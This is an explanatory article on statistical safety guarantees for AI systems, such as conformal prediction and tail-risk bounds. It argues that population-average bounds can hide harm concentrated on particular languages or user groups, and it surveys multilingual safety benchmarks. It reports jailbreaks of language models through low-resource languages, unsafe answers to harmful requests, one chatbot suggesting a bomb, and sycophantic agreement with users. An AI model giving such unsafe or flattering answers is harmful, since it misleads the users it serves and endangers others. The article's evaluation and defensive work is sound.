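# How population-average safety guarantees can hide harm concentrated on particular users or topics

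## What a population-average guarantee promises

A statistical safety guarantee is a proven upper limit on how often an AI system produces a harmful or false output. The usual kind, called a marginal or population-average guarantee, bounds the harm rate averaged over the whole population of queries the system receives. The harm rate is the expected loss per query, where the loss is 1 for a harmful or false output and 0 otherwise. A marginal bound can hold even while speakers of one language, or people who ask about one topic, receive harmful or false outputs at a rate far above it. Statisticians and computer scientists have therefore developed stronger guarantees for groups named in advance, for overlapping groups and for single queries, but each requires more data or sacrifices some usefulness. Most of them build on the methods that produce the marginal guarantee.

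A safety filter for a language model can use a second model to score how dangerous each answer looks, then withhold every answer whose score lies beyond a threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studied a filter of roughly this design, which raises an alarm the first time a safety rating drops below a fixed value. On a collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, alarms based on the safety classifier Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% of the harmful ones. The score alone doesn't let a developer promise anything about the answers that get through. The developer also needs a calibration set, meaning labelled examples held out from training, to check how scores relate to harm.

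### Exchangeability and split conformal prediction

Calibration examples are informative about a new query only if we assume that the examples and the query are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random variables as exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though they depend on one another. For a safety filter, this means that if someone shuffled the new query among the calibration examples, no statistical test could pick it out.

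The assumption fails when the mix of users changes or when attackers learn to evade the filter. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, on which the model's unfiltered error rate was above the target. In 14 of 16 such transfers, the filtered output missed the target.

Split conformal prediction turns exchangeability into a guarantee. The textbook case is a classifier that looks at a photograph and returns a set of labels meant to contain the right one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the steps:

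1. Train the model, and keep back n labelled examples that it has never seen.
2. Give each of these examples a score that is high when the model does badly on it, for instance one minus the probability that the model assigned to the true label.
3. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up, and α is the error rate that the developer is willing to accept.
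4. For a new photograph, return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

The returned set contains the true label exactly when that label's score is at or below the threshold. The probability of this event is the coverage, which is at least 1−α because of how the scores rank. Adding the new example's still unknown score to the n calibration scores gives n+1 scores. If there are no ties, exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to have any rank, so the probability that it is among the k smallest is k/(n+1). With k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, that probability is at least 1−α.

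With n = 99 and α = 0.1, (n+1)(1−α) is 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. The new score is equally likely to take any of 100 ranks, and in 90 of them it lies at or below the threshold, so coverage is 90%.

This argument does not depend on the quality of the model or the shape of the data, which is why statisticians call the guarantee distribution-free. A worthless score still gives valid coverage, but the sets are too large or too arbitrary to be useful. A small calibration set has a similar effect. At α = 0.01, the developer needs at least 99 examples to get a finite threshold. With fewer, the rank in step 3 is past the end of the list, so the set has to include every label.

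### Conformal risk control

Some harms come in degrees. A medical summary may omit one of ten important facts, or all ten. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to any loss that has an upper limit B and that can only fall, or stay level, as the threshold tightens. Write λ for the strictness of the filter and R̂(λ) for the average loss on the n calibration examples at that strictness. The method picks the least strict λ for which

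n/(n+1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

Because the new query's loss is not yet known, the term B/(n+1) counts it as the worst possible loss, B. With n = 99, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the losses on the calibration set can total at most 9.

The proof compares this rule with an imaginary one, in which the developer also knows the losses on the new query and chooses the least strict λ at which the average loss over all n+1 examples is at most α. By exchangeability, the new query is a random draw from those n+1 examples, so its expected loss under the imaginary rule is at most α. The real rule uses the largest possible loss for the new query, so it is at least as strict. A stricter filter cannot increase the loss, so the expected loss under the real rule is also at most α. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the formula reduces to split conformal prediction.

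In one test, the loss was the fraction of a gut polyp's pixels that an image model failed to mark. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 0.1, the loss averaged 0.0987 over 1,000 random splits of the data. The guarantee depends on the requirement that the loss never rises as the filter tightens. For losses that can both rise and fall, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct cases in which the expected loss is arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target.

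### Bounds on the expected rate and bounds that hold with high probability

Split conformal prediction and conformal risk control both bound an average over possible calibration sets as well as new queries. A developer usually draws only one calibration set, and its coverage can differ from that average. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of coverage across calibration sets of n independent examples with continuous scores. If α is the allowed error rate, coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters n+1−l and l, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. For n = 99 and α = 0.1, this has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Nearly half of all calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and it stays there until someone recalibrates. With 1,000 examples, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

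A guarantee about the filter actually in use therefore needs a different form, in which the harm rate is at most α with probability at least 1−η over the calibration draw. The parameter η is the permitted chance that an unlucky calibration sample makes the guarantee false. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) obtains such bounds by testing, for each candidate threshold, the hypothesis that its harm rate exceeds α. If k of n calibration answers were harmful, the test computes the probability of seeing k or fewer at a true rate of α. When that probability is η or less, the developer rejects the hypothesis and certifies the threshold.

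Testing hundreds of thresholds this way would multiply the chances of a false certificate. One remedy is to fix the order of the tests beforehand, commonly from the strictest threshold to the loosest, and stop at the first failure. Instead of fixing α, one can also use the same binomial calculation to solve for the highest harm rate at which a count this low would still have probability η. That rate is the Clopper-Pearson upper bound, and a threshold passes the test when its bound is at most α.

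The extra assurance requires more data. For α = 0.01 and η = 0.05, a developer testing a single threshold needs 299 calibration answers, none of them harmful, because 0.99 to the power 299 is just under 0.05. If one answer is harmful, the developer needs 473 answers in total. A bound on the expected rate alone requires only 99 harmless answers. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates write that high-probability coverage bounds for split conformal prediction depend on independent draws from one distribution, because if the draws are only exchangeable, the calibration scores may not come close to their true distribution.

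High-probability guarantees also appear more conservative in practice. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a layer that flags errors in medical summaries, with a target of 15% for each of two risks. Under conformal risk control, an average of 5.7% to 12.8% of documents, depending on the dataset, contained an invented statement that the layer failed to flag. For omissions they used Learn then Test with η = 0.05, and the average share left unflagged was 2.0% to 10.4%. They attribute the lower range to the stricter form of guarantee. The two risks differ in kind, so the comparison is loose, but the difference is in the direction the theory predicts. Schirmer and colleagues suggest the high-probability bound where a single violation has serious consequences and calibration data are plentiful.

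Papers use "conformal risk control" for two different guarantees. Schirmer and colleagues use it for a bound on the expected rate, as its inventors did. Kotte uses it for a bound that holds with probability 1−η, as do *IntroConformal* (2026), which covers models that take images as well as text, and *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026). The latter two obtain the bound through Learn then Test. Anyone assessing a safety claim has to check whether the formula bounds an expectation or contains an η (which many papers write as δ).

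### The conformal factuality filter

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) extends these methods to free text, where nobody can list all the answers a language model might give and return the plausible ones as a set. The paper instead treats a statement as the set of more specific statements that imply it. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is correct whichever Kentucky farm he was born on. The method deletes claims from an answer, which makes the answer less specific and so enlarges its set.

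In their implementation, GPT-4 breaks an answer into separate claims, each claim receives a confidence score, and a filter deletes every claim that scores below a threshold. To calibrate the filter, annotators mark the claims in n sample answers as true or false. For each answer, the developer then finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. These n thresholds are the conformal scores, and the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest becomes the threshold for all future answers. By the rank argument, the next answer has a probability of at least 1−α of containing no false claims after filtering. An answer with all its claims removed counts as correct, so a safe threshold always exists.

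The filter raised the share of fully correct GPT-4 answers from 30% to 80% on FActScore, a test built on short biographies, and from 75% to 95% on a set of mathematics problems, while keeping most of the claims. But when *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) set the level at 90% for medical questions, using a confidence score from Mohri and Hashimoto's work, only 24% of the claims remained on average. A score learned from data raised this to 39%. One answer about the shingles vaccine lost nearly all its content.

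The guarantee holds relative to the annotators' labels, so a false claim that they accepted as true does not count against it. It also applies to the claims left after filtering, before anyone rewrites them as readable prose. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) objects that using a language model for this rewriting can reintroduce invented claims.

### Abstention and selective risk

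A filter abstains when it withholds an answer, and its participation is the share of queries it answers. Harmful answers can then be counted per query received or per query answered. The rate per query answered is the selective risk, which equals the rate per query received divided by participation.

The choice of denominator can change what a figure means. *CORA* (2026) describes a safeguard for AI agents that operate a phone's screen. Its loss is 1 when the agent carries out a harmful action and 0 when the safeguard blocks it, so the average is taken over all proposed actions, including blocked ones. The paper interprets α = 0.01 to mean that on average at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. But if the safeguard let through only a quarter of the proposed actions, 4% of the actions carried out could be harmful under the same bound.

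Selective risk is closer to what a person who receives an answer cares about, but it is harder to control because a stricter threshold can raise it. Suppose 100 answers pass the filter and 5 are harmful. If a stricter threshold withholds 20 more answers, all harmless, selective risk rises from 5% to 6.25%. Conformal risk control does not allow for a loss that can rise this way, but Learn then Test does. Angelopoulos and colleagues demonstrated it on image classification with a classifier that could abstain, counting errors only among the images it labeled.

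The system must also abstain at some minimum rate, however well it is calibrated. Let μ be the harm rate with no filter, and suppose the system answers a share p of queries at a selective risk of at most α. The answered queries contribute at most αp to μ. The withheld ones contribute at most 1−p, if all of them would have been harmful. So μ ≤ αp + (1−p), and the abstention rate 1−p must be at least (μ−α)/(1−α). Kotte computed this floor for a target of 10% on open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. When the task was to pick out names in news text, the largest model had an error rate of 24% and had to abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs. The smallest had an error rate of 42% and had to abstain on at least 35.6%. On a set of open-ended factual questions, where the average error rate was 80%, the floor was 78%.

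### What the probability averages over

The probability in a marginal guarantee such as "harmless with probability 99%" is an average over several things, although readers may apply it to the answer on the screen. It averages over the calibration sample, unless the guarantee is a high-probability bound, which accounts for that sample separately through η. It also averages over all the queries people ask and over outcomes, since the same question can have different true answers in different cases and a language model can word its reply differently each time.

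The guarantee averages over queries, and the formulas contain no symbol for the person who sends them. Users still affect the average through the queries they send, so someone who sends a hundred a day counts a hundred times as much as someone who sends one.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions have 95% marginal coverage. The predictions could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for older patients. Bedi and colleagues state that their guarantees for medical summaries are marginal and offer no control for a particular document or subgroup.

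In symbols, divide the queries into groups that do not overlap, and let π_g be the share of group g and r_g its harm rate. The marginal guarantee is then

Σ π_g · r_g ≤ α.

For selective risk, the weights are the groups' shares of the answered queries, so they shift when the filter abstains more for one group than for another. In both cases, the bound applies only to the weighted sum. Any single r_g can exceed α if lower rates in other groups offset the excess, and a smaller group's excess takes less to offset because the group has less weight.

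## How much harm an average can hide

Harm concentrates on a group when the group's harm rate r_g is higher than the rate R for the whole population. The ratio r_g/R measures the degree of concentration and equals the group's share of all failures divided by its share of all queries. A marginal guarantee at level α hides the concentration when R ≤ α < r_g.

### The highest rate the bound allows

No term in the weighted sum R = Σ π_g · r_g is negative, so any single term is at most R, which is at most α. Dividing π_g · r_g ≤ α by the group's share gives

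r_g ≤ α/π_g.

With α = 1%, a group that sends half of all queries can have at most 2% of its queries fail, and a group that sends a tenth can have at most 10% fail. For a group whose share of queries is α or less, the bound is 100% or more, so every one of its queries can fail.

Suppose a service has a million conversations a day and α = 1%, which allows 10,000 failures. One language accounts for 0.5% of traffic, or 5,000 conversations, and 60% of these fail. If 7,000 of the other 995,000 conversations also fail, a rate of about 0.70%, the service exactly meets the bound, but 30% of all failures occur in 0.5% of conversations. A conversation in this language is about 85 times as likely to fail as any other.

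A small improvement for the majority is enough to keep the average unchanged. If every language had started at 1%, a fall to 0.70% in the others would offset the rise to 60% in this one.

### How a single threshold creates the gap

A single conformal threshold can cause this even when nobody has neglected the language, if the model's high scores, which mark bad performance, are more common in that language than in the population as a whole.

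Let F_g(t) be the share of group g's examples that score at or below t. The same function for the whole population is the weighted average of the F_g. With a large calibration set, split conformal prediction uses one threshold q for all groups, set where the population's function reaches 1−α. Group g's coverage is then F_g(q). Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* that a group's coverage falls short of 1−α exactly when the group would need a threshold above q to reach it.

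Suppose that scores follow an exponential distribution, with mean 1 in the other languages and mean 9.7 in the rare language. The common threshold for α = 1% is then 4.96. About 0.70% of scores in the other languages exceed it, and 60% of scores in the rare language do, as in the traffic example. If the two groups were calibrated separately, the threshold would be 4.61 for the other languages and 44.7 for the rare language. The rare language raises the common threshold by only 0.35 because it supplies one calibration example in 200.

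More calibration data will not close this gap, because it only locates 4.96 more precisely, and 4.96 is the wrong threshold for that language. Zhong and colleagues found, as expected, that in forecasts of Alzheimer's biomarkers, coverage in the larger groups fell as their tails grew heavier than the population's (a correlation of −0.83). They also bound a group's shortfall by α(1−π_g)/π_g, which is the inequality above with α subtracted from both sides. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) proves that a common threshold keeps a group's coverage close to the target if the group's scores are distributed much like everyone else's.

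By construction, the weighted average of the F_g(q) equals 1−α, so if coverage falls below that level in one group, it must be above it in another. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) tested a common threshold for African-language texts on two datasets, and it met its 90% target overall on both. Coverage was 77.5% for Somali on one dataset and 93% for Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba on the other. An audit of the overall rate would not reveal these differences, however large its sample.

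### Queries and people

A per-query harm rate doesn't show how failures are distributed across users. Suppose every user sends 50 queries, and each query fails independently 1% of the time. Then 60.5% of users (0.99^50) see no failures, about 39.5% see at least one, and only about 1 in 600 see more than three. The same marginal guarantee holds if all the failures fall on 1% of users, in which case every query from those users fails and the other 99% of users never see a failure.

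A group's share of traffic can also be far below its share of people. Suppose that speakers of the rare language have 5 conversations a day each and everyone else has 50. The 5,000 conversations in that language then come from 1,000 people, and the other 995,000 come from 19,900. Speakers of the language make up 4.8% of users but produce only 0.5% of the traffic. If we average the harm rate over users instead of conversations, it is 3.5%, which is above the 1% bound.

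Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, cite earlier work on a feedback loop in which poor performance drives away users from a group that is already small. The average improves as they leave. If the rare language lost half its traffic, the overall harm rate would fall from 1% to 0.85% without any answer getting better. A developer who recalibrated to 1% could then loosen the filter.

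### Harms of unequal severity

A loss of 0 or 1 counts a wrong film title and a wrong drug dose equally. Suppose that each failure in the rare language does ten times as much damage as a failure elsewhere, perhaps because its speakers use the service mainly for medical questions. The language's 3,000 failures then do as much damage as 30,000 failures elsewhere, so it accounts for 81% of the total damage but 30% of the failures.

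A graded loss can record differences in severity, but averaging it causes the same problem. If the loss runs from 0 to 4 and the bound is 0.5, one query in eight can have the maximum loss. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) simulated three groups of equal size under such a bound. The average loss was 0.497, but the hardest group averaged 1.091, more than twice the bound. The inequality would have allowed that group up to 1.5.

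### Chance differences between groups

Groups can also appear to differ because of sampling noise, especially when they are small. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested two models on multiple-choice questions. Overall coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in every setting. With a 90% target, one model's coverage ranged from 78% to 96% across subjects in Arabic and from 81% to 96% in English.

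The lowest English figure, 81.2% for microbiology, comes from 74 questions. If true coverage were 90%, a sample of that size would give a result this low about 1.4% of the time. With twenty such subjects, at least one would have a result this low about a quarter of the time. Surgery in Arabic, at 78.3% on 128 questions, is much harder to attribute to chance.

To deal with this problem, *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used intervals wide enough for all its comparisons to hold at once with 95% probability. The study applied one confidence threshold to requests in 51 languages on three commercial systems. A system would handle a request automatically if it cleared the threshold and otherwise pass it to a person. Participation was lower than in English in all 50 other languages on every system, and the intervals confirmed the difference for 44 to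 47 of them. A smaller exploratory run, with 150 requests per language instead of 1,000, could confirm it for only 23. Real gaps become easier to detect with more data, while chance differences tend to shrink.

Sampling noise can also hide a gap. A calibration set of 1,000 conversations would contain about five in the rare language. If conversations in that language failed 10% of the time, ten times the permitted average, a sample of five would still contain no failures 59% of the time.

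### The worst set of queries of a given size

We can't measure r_g for a group that nobody has named, but we can ask how high the average harm rate could be in any group above a certain size. Let μ(x) be the query-level harm rate, the probability that the system's answer to query x is harmful, and let δ be the minimum share of traffic a group needs to be protected.

The worst set of share δ consists of the queries with the highest μ. If a set left out a query with a higher rate than one it contained, swapping the two would raise the set's average. A larger set would have to add queries with lower or equal rates, so it can't do worse. The average of μ over the worst share δ is known in finance as the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Li and colleagues use the standard formula

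CVaR_δ(μ) = min over t of { t + E[(μ − t)₊]/δ },

where (μ − t)₊ is the amount by which μ exceeds t, or zero if it does not.

For any number t and any set with a share of at least δ, the set's average of μ is at most t plus its average of (μ − t)₊. This second average is at most E[(μ − t)₊]/δ, because the set can't contain more excess than the whole population does, so the limit holds for every such group. The limit is tightest when t is the cutoff between the worst share δ and the rest, where the worst set reaches it exactly. With t = 0, the limit is R/δ, as in the earlier inequality.

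In the traffic example, suppose that each conversation in the rare language has a 60% chance of failing and each of the others has a 0.70% chance. The table compares the worst average with the ceiling that follows from α alone.

| Smallest protected share δ | Worst average harm rate | Ceiling from α/δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 60% | 100% |
| 1% | 30.4% | 100% |
| 5% | 6.6% | 20% |
| 20% | 2.2% | 5% |
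| 100% | 1% | 1% |

Li and colleagues also ask how large a group must be for its worst possible average to be acceptable. If 5% were acceptable here, the answer would be 6.9% of traffic, because no group of that size or larger could average above 5%, whatever its members had in common.

Nobody observes μ directly, because each query yields one outcome, harmful or harmless, and not a probability. Li and colleagues therefore train a second model to predict the loss from attributes that the evaluator chooses, such as age and race, and then correct for that model's errors. The result covers every group that those attributes can describe, alone or in combination, but it can still miss groups that they can't describe.

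Measuring harm to small groups also takes a lot of data. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, estimating CVaR takes about 1/δ times as many observations as estimating an ordinary average to the same precision. For δ = 0.5%, that is 200 times as many.

### Tail risk

Tail-risk methods usually apply CVaR to the losses instead of the query-level rates. If each loss is 0 or 1 and the overall harm rate is 1%, the worst 1% of outcomes are exactly the failures, so the CVaR of the loss at that level is 100%. This is true both of the service with the failing language and of a service where every query has the same 1% chance of failing, even though the CVaR of the query-level rate μ is only 1% in the second service.

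The CVaR of the loss still limits the harm to any group of share δ or more. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes a training method that uses this fact to protect unlabeled groups by minimizing the loss over the fraction of examples with the highest loss. But for a loss of 0 or 1, the CVaR is R/δ, up to a maximum of 100%, so it contains no more information than the average. To guarantee a harm rate of at most 5% this way for every group with at least 0.5% of traffic, the service would have to cut its overall rate to 0.025%, or from 10,000 failures a day to 250.

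Graded losses, such as toxicity scores, are more informative. In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) choose among candidate system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. They certify a prompt if an upper bound on a chosen feature of the loss distribution is low enough. That feature can be the mean, a quantile, CVaR or the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality.

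In one test, Zollo and colleagues required that the toxicity score stay at or below 0.05 for 92.5% of the population, with 95% probability over the validation data. Of 20 candidate prompts, the one that produced the most helpful replies by score exceeded this limit. Under that prompt, the chatbot's reply at the 92.5th percentile of toxicity suggested a bomb in answer to a question about sabotaging a roller coaster. The method selected a different prompt, under which the chatbot refused the same request. But a quantile bound doesn't limit how toxic the other 7.5% of replies can be. Zollo and colleagues caution that their guarantees do not cover each individual, and that it is unknown which individuals are covered. They can bound the difference in median loss between groups, such as male and female users, but only if the data include each user's group.

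*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also bounds the average over the tail. Its system generates several replies to each prompt and keeps those that an automatic scorer rates below a threshold. The threshold is set so that the CVaR of human toxicity ratings stays below a target. The CVaR stayed below the target on held-out prompts, although a second automatic scorer was used in place of human raters. The guarantee is exact only in the limit of a large calibration set, and it applies only to prompts from the same distribution as that set.

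That bound pools all prompts and replies. One setting limits the average toxicity of the worst 10% of replies to 0.25, out of a maximum of 1. The total toxicity of those replies is then at most 0.1 × 0.25, or 2.5% of the total if every reply were maximally toxic. A group that sends 2.5% of prompts or fewer could therefore receive maximally toxic replies every time. The worst replies might also be spread thinly over all users, since the bound doesn't identify who receives them.

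### When the mix of users changes

Concentrated harm can exist without distribution shift, when new queries still match the calibration data, but it makes the guarantee fragile if a shift occurs. If the groups' shares move from π_g to π′_g and their harm rates r_g stay the same, the overall rate becomes Σ π′_g · r_g. The new shares make no difference if all groups have the same rate, but if the rates differ, growth in a high-rate group's share raises the average.

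Suppose the service launches in a new country and the rare language grows from 0.5% to 2% of traffic. The overall harm rate becomes 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 0.70%, or about 1.9%. That is nearly twice the guaranteed level, even though the filter and each language's failure rate have stayed the same.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this with small open-weight models that could decline to answer. They set one threshold to limit errors to 10% of answered questions, then changed the proportions of easy, medium and hard questions. The error rate exceeded 10% in up to 47% of trials. Without the change, it exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of trials on a set of science questions, which was still more than the 5% of trials they had allowed for. They attribute that excess to small calibration sets.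 They had sorted questions by difficulty using the same confidence score that determined which ones the model answered, which might have exaggerated the effect, but the failure persisted when they measured difficulty with a different model's score.

CVaR also puts an upper bound on the average harm that a change in the population's mix can produce. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent definition of CVaR as the worst average over all reweightings in which no part of the population becomes more than 1/δ times as common. The rare language grew fourfold, from 0.5% to 2%, which corresponds to δ = 25%. The CVaR at that level is 1.9%, so no other change of mix within the fourfold limit could have been worse.

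A bound that holds within every group gives stronger protection. If each r_g is at most α, then Σ π′_g · r_g is at most α for any new shares π′_g, because the shares still add up to 1. *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (2026) uses this argument to show that coverage guaranteed for each group still holds when the groups' shares change. The guarantee requires the distribution of scores within each group to stay the same, so it would not apply if, for example, speakers of one language began to ask harder questions.

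## Where harm concentrates in language models

The 60% failure rate in the traffic example was hypothetical. Researchers have measured real differences between languages and between kinds of users, but mostly on benchmarks (fixed sets of test prompts) rather than on the queries a service receives.

Benchmark figures need converting before we can compare them with a bound, because most multilingual safety benchmarks contain only harmful requests and measure the share that a model answers unsafely. A group's harm rate r_g averages over harmless queries as well. If 1% of the queries in a language are harmful requests and the model answers 79% of them unsafely, they add 0.79 percentage points to the language's harm rate, which could still be within a bound of 1%. The ratio between two languages on a benchmark carries over to their harm rates only if harmful requests are equally common in both.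 An unsafe answer may harm someone other than the user who sent the request, so the people harmed are not always speakers of the less protected language.

### The language gap of 2023 and its replication

The best-known result comes from *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023), which found that GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to under 1% of harmful requests in English and 79% in low-resource languages, those with little text available for training. The 79% includes every request that drew an unsafe answer in at least one of the low-resource languages tested, so the rate for any single language was lower. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, puts the rate for high-resource languages in the same experiment below 15%. In the same period, Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, a benchmark in ten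 languages, and found harmful content about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

In *ROK-FORTRESS* (May 2026), Lee, Maurya and colleagues repeated the MultiJail test on 13 newer models. They collected 81,900 responses, or 630 per model in each language. On average, 22.2% of responses were unsafe in the high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese) and 24.5% in the low-resource ones (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). The table gives each model's gap, which is its unsafe rate in the low-resource languages minus its rate in the high-resource ones.

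| Model | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.04 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 |
| Kimi K2 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 |

Lee and colleagues write that all frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have gaps within 1 percentage point. Their figures support this for OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro has a gap of 2.8 points.

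The overall gap of 2.3 points comes from three of the 13 models. Llama 3.1, EXAONE 3.5 and Mistral Large 3 have gaps of 8.8 to 17.4 points, while the other ten average about −0.2. Lee and colleagues describe all 13 as models of 2025 and 2026, but Llama 3.1, EXAONE 3.5 and Gemma 2 came out in 2024. The two largest gaps belong to Llama 3.1 and EXAONE 3.5, which are small models of an earlier generation. But Mistral Large 3, a recent model with 675 billion parameters, also has a large gap.

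The significance tests are hard to interpret, and the sizes of the gaps are more informative. Lee and colleagues give p = 0.24 for the overall gap of 2.3 points, although a gap that large across some 57,000 responses would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the responses were independent. They also mark Qwen 3's gap of −1.5 points as significant, but not Llama 3.1's gap of 17.4 points.

Equal rates are also not the same as low rates. Even in the high-resource languages, more than one response in five was unsafe.

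The main experiment in *ROK-FORTRESS* compared English with Korean on 1,235 tasks about national security and public safety. Lee and colleagues scored responses from 0 to 100, giving more weight to more dangerous content. Across 14 models, scores averaged about 10 points lower in Korean, so the English prompts drew more harmful answers. This may be partly because experts had refined many of the prompts in English against American models, and the prompts lost some of their effect in translation.

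To check this, the team reduced each task to a short, direct request. Models then complied with 9.6% of requests, and the average difference between Korean and English shrank to 0.9 percentage points. But this average combined opposite results, with five closed models complying 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English and five general-purpose open-weight models complying 6.0 points more often. Some of the extra protection in Korean came from refusing more prompts in general, since models refused harmless prompts up to about twice as often in Korean as in English.

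### Why other studies from 2026 still find gaps

Most of the remaining evidence for a language gap comes from small open-weight models. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, gave three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters 572 harmful requests in each of 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of the requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Qwen 2.5 7B's refusal rate fell from 85.6% in high-resource languages to 28.8% in low-resource ones, while Gemma 2 9B's fell less, from 94.5% to 70.3%.

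*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) reports a smaller test of Llama 3.1 8B, using 75 harmful requests in English and the same 75 in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. None of the English responses was unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 responses in the other languages (9.3%).

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models of 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever the facts. Each prompt came with two prewritten replies, one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, and the test recorded which reply the model assigned a higher probability. In high-resource languages, this was the agreeing reply 20.5% to 37.3% of the time. In five languages almost absent from the models' training, including Khmer and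 Lao, the range was 35.2% to 57.2%.

All three studies and the MultiJail replication included Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of model cannot explain why their results for it differ so much.

| Study | Outcome counted | Languages compared | Gap for Llama 3.1 8B (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | Harmful request not refused | 10 high-resource, 6 low-resource | 51.0 |
| Lee and colleagues | Unsafe answer | 4 high-resource, 3 low-resource | 17.4 |
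| Shah and colleagues | Agreeing reply preferred | 19 high-resource, 5 almost absent from training | 11.1 |
| Gaikwad | Unsafe answer | English, 5 others | 9.3 |

Part of the spread comes from what each study counts as a failure. Aziz and colleagues count any answer other than a refusal, even if it is garbled or useless. Lee and Gaikwad count only answers that a classifier or judge model labels unsafe. A model that answers in unusable Burmese instead of refusing fails the refusal test but might not produce an unsafe answer.

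Each of the six low-resource languages in the refusal test makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Only one of them, Swahili, is also in the low-resource group of the MultiJail replication, so the replication gives no evidence about Amharic, Khmer or Sinhala on frontier models.

#### Safety or capability

Gaikwad warns that 25 requests in the original test, all for copyrighted text, measured capability instead of safety. The model reproduced English song lyrics on request but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. Gaikwad left these requests out of the results. Including them would have made English look less safe for a reason unrelated to safeguards.

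The same concern applies to the sycophancy figures, in the opposite direction. A model that understood neither reply would prefer the agreeing one about half the time. Qwen 2.5 7B did so 26.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 45.2% in the five rarest. This rise is roughly what we would expect if the model had stopped understanding the text. Shah and colleagues argue that their method separates alignment from fluency because the model writes nothing. That removes errors in generated text, but not failures to understand the prompt or the replies. In some cases the models preferred the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time. Random choice cannot explain this, but a consistent difference in wording between the two replies could.

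The study also has evidence that training makes a difference. Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, preferred the agreeing reply 20.5% of the time in high-resource languages and 19.5% in the low-resource group, which includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, but 56.8% in the five rarest languages. Gemma 3 12B also had nearly equal rates in the high-resource and low-resource groups (26.0% and 26.9%), but 39.2% in the rarest languages. Whether the gap comes from language understanding or safety training, better coverage closed it only for the languages it reached.

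#### Translated and local content

A translated benchmark can only reveal harms that its authors thought of in the original language. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a test in Hausa in which a language model presented toxic local products as safe for people. An English benchmark, and therefore its translation, would be unlikely to include a question about those products.

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026 using harmful requests written directly in four West African languages. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, but only 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about 2 million speakers. Each language had only 14 requests, but the drop from about 13 refusals in English to 5 in Igala is unlikely to be chance.

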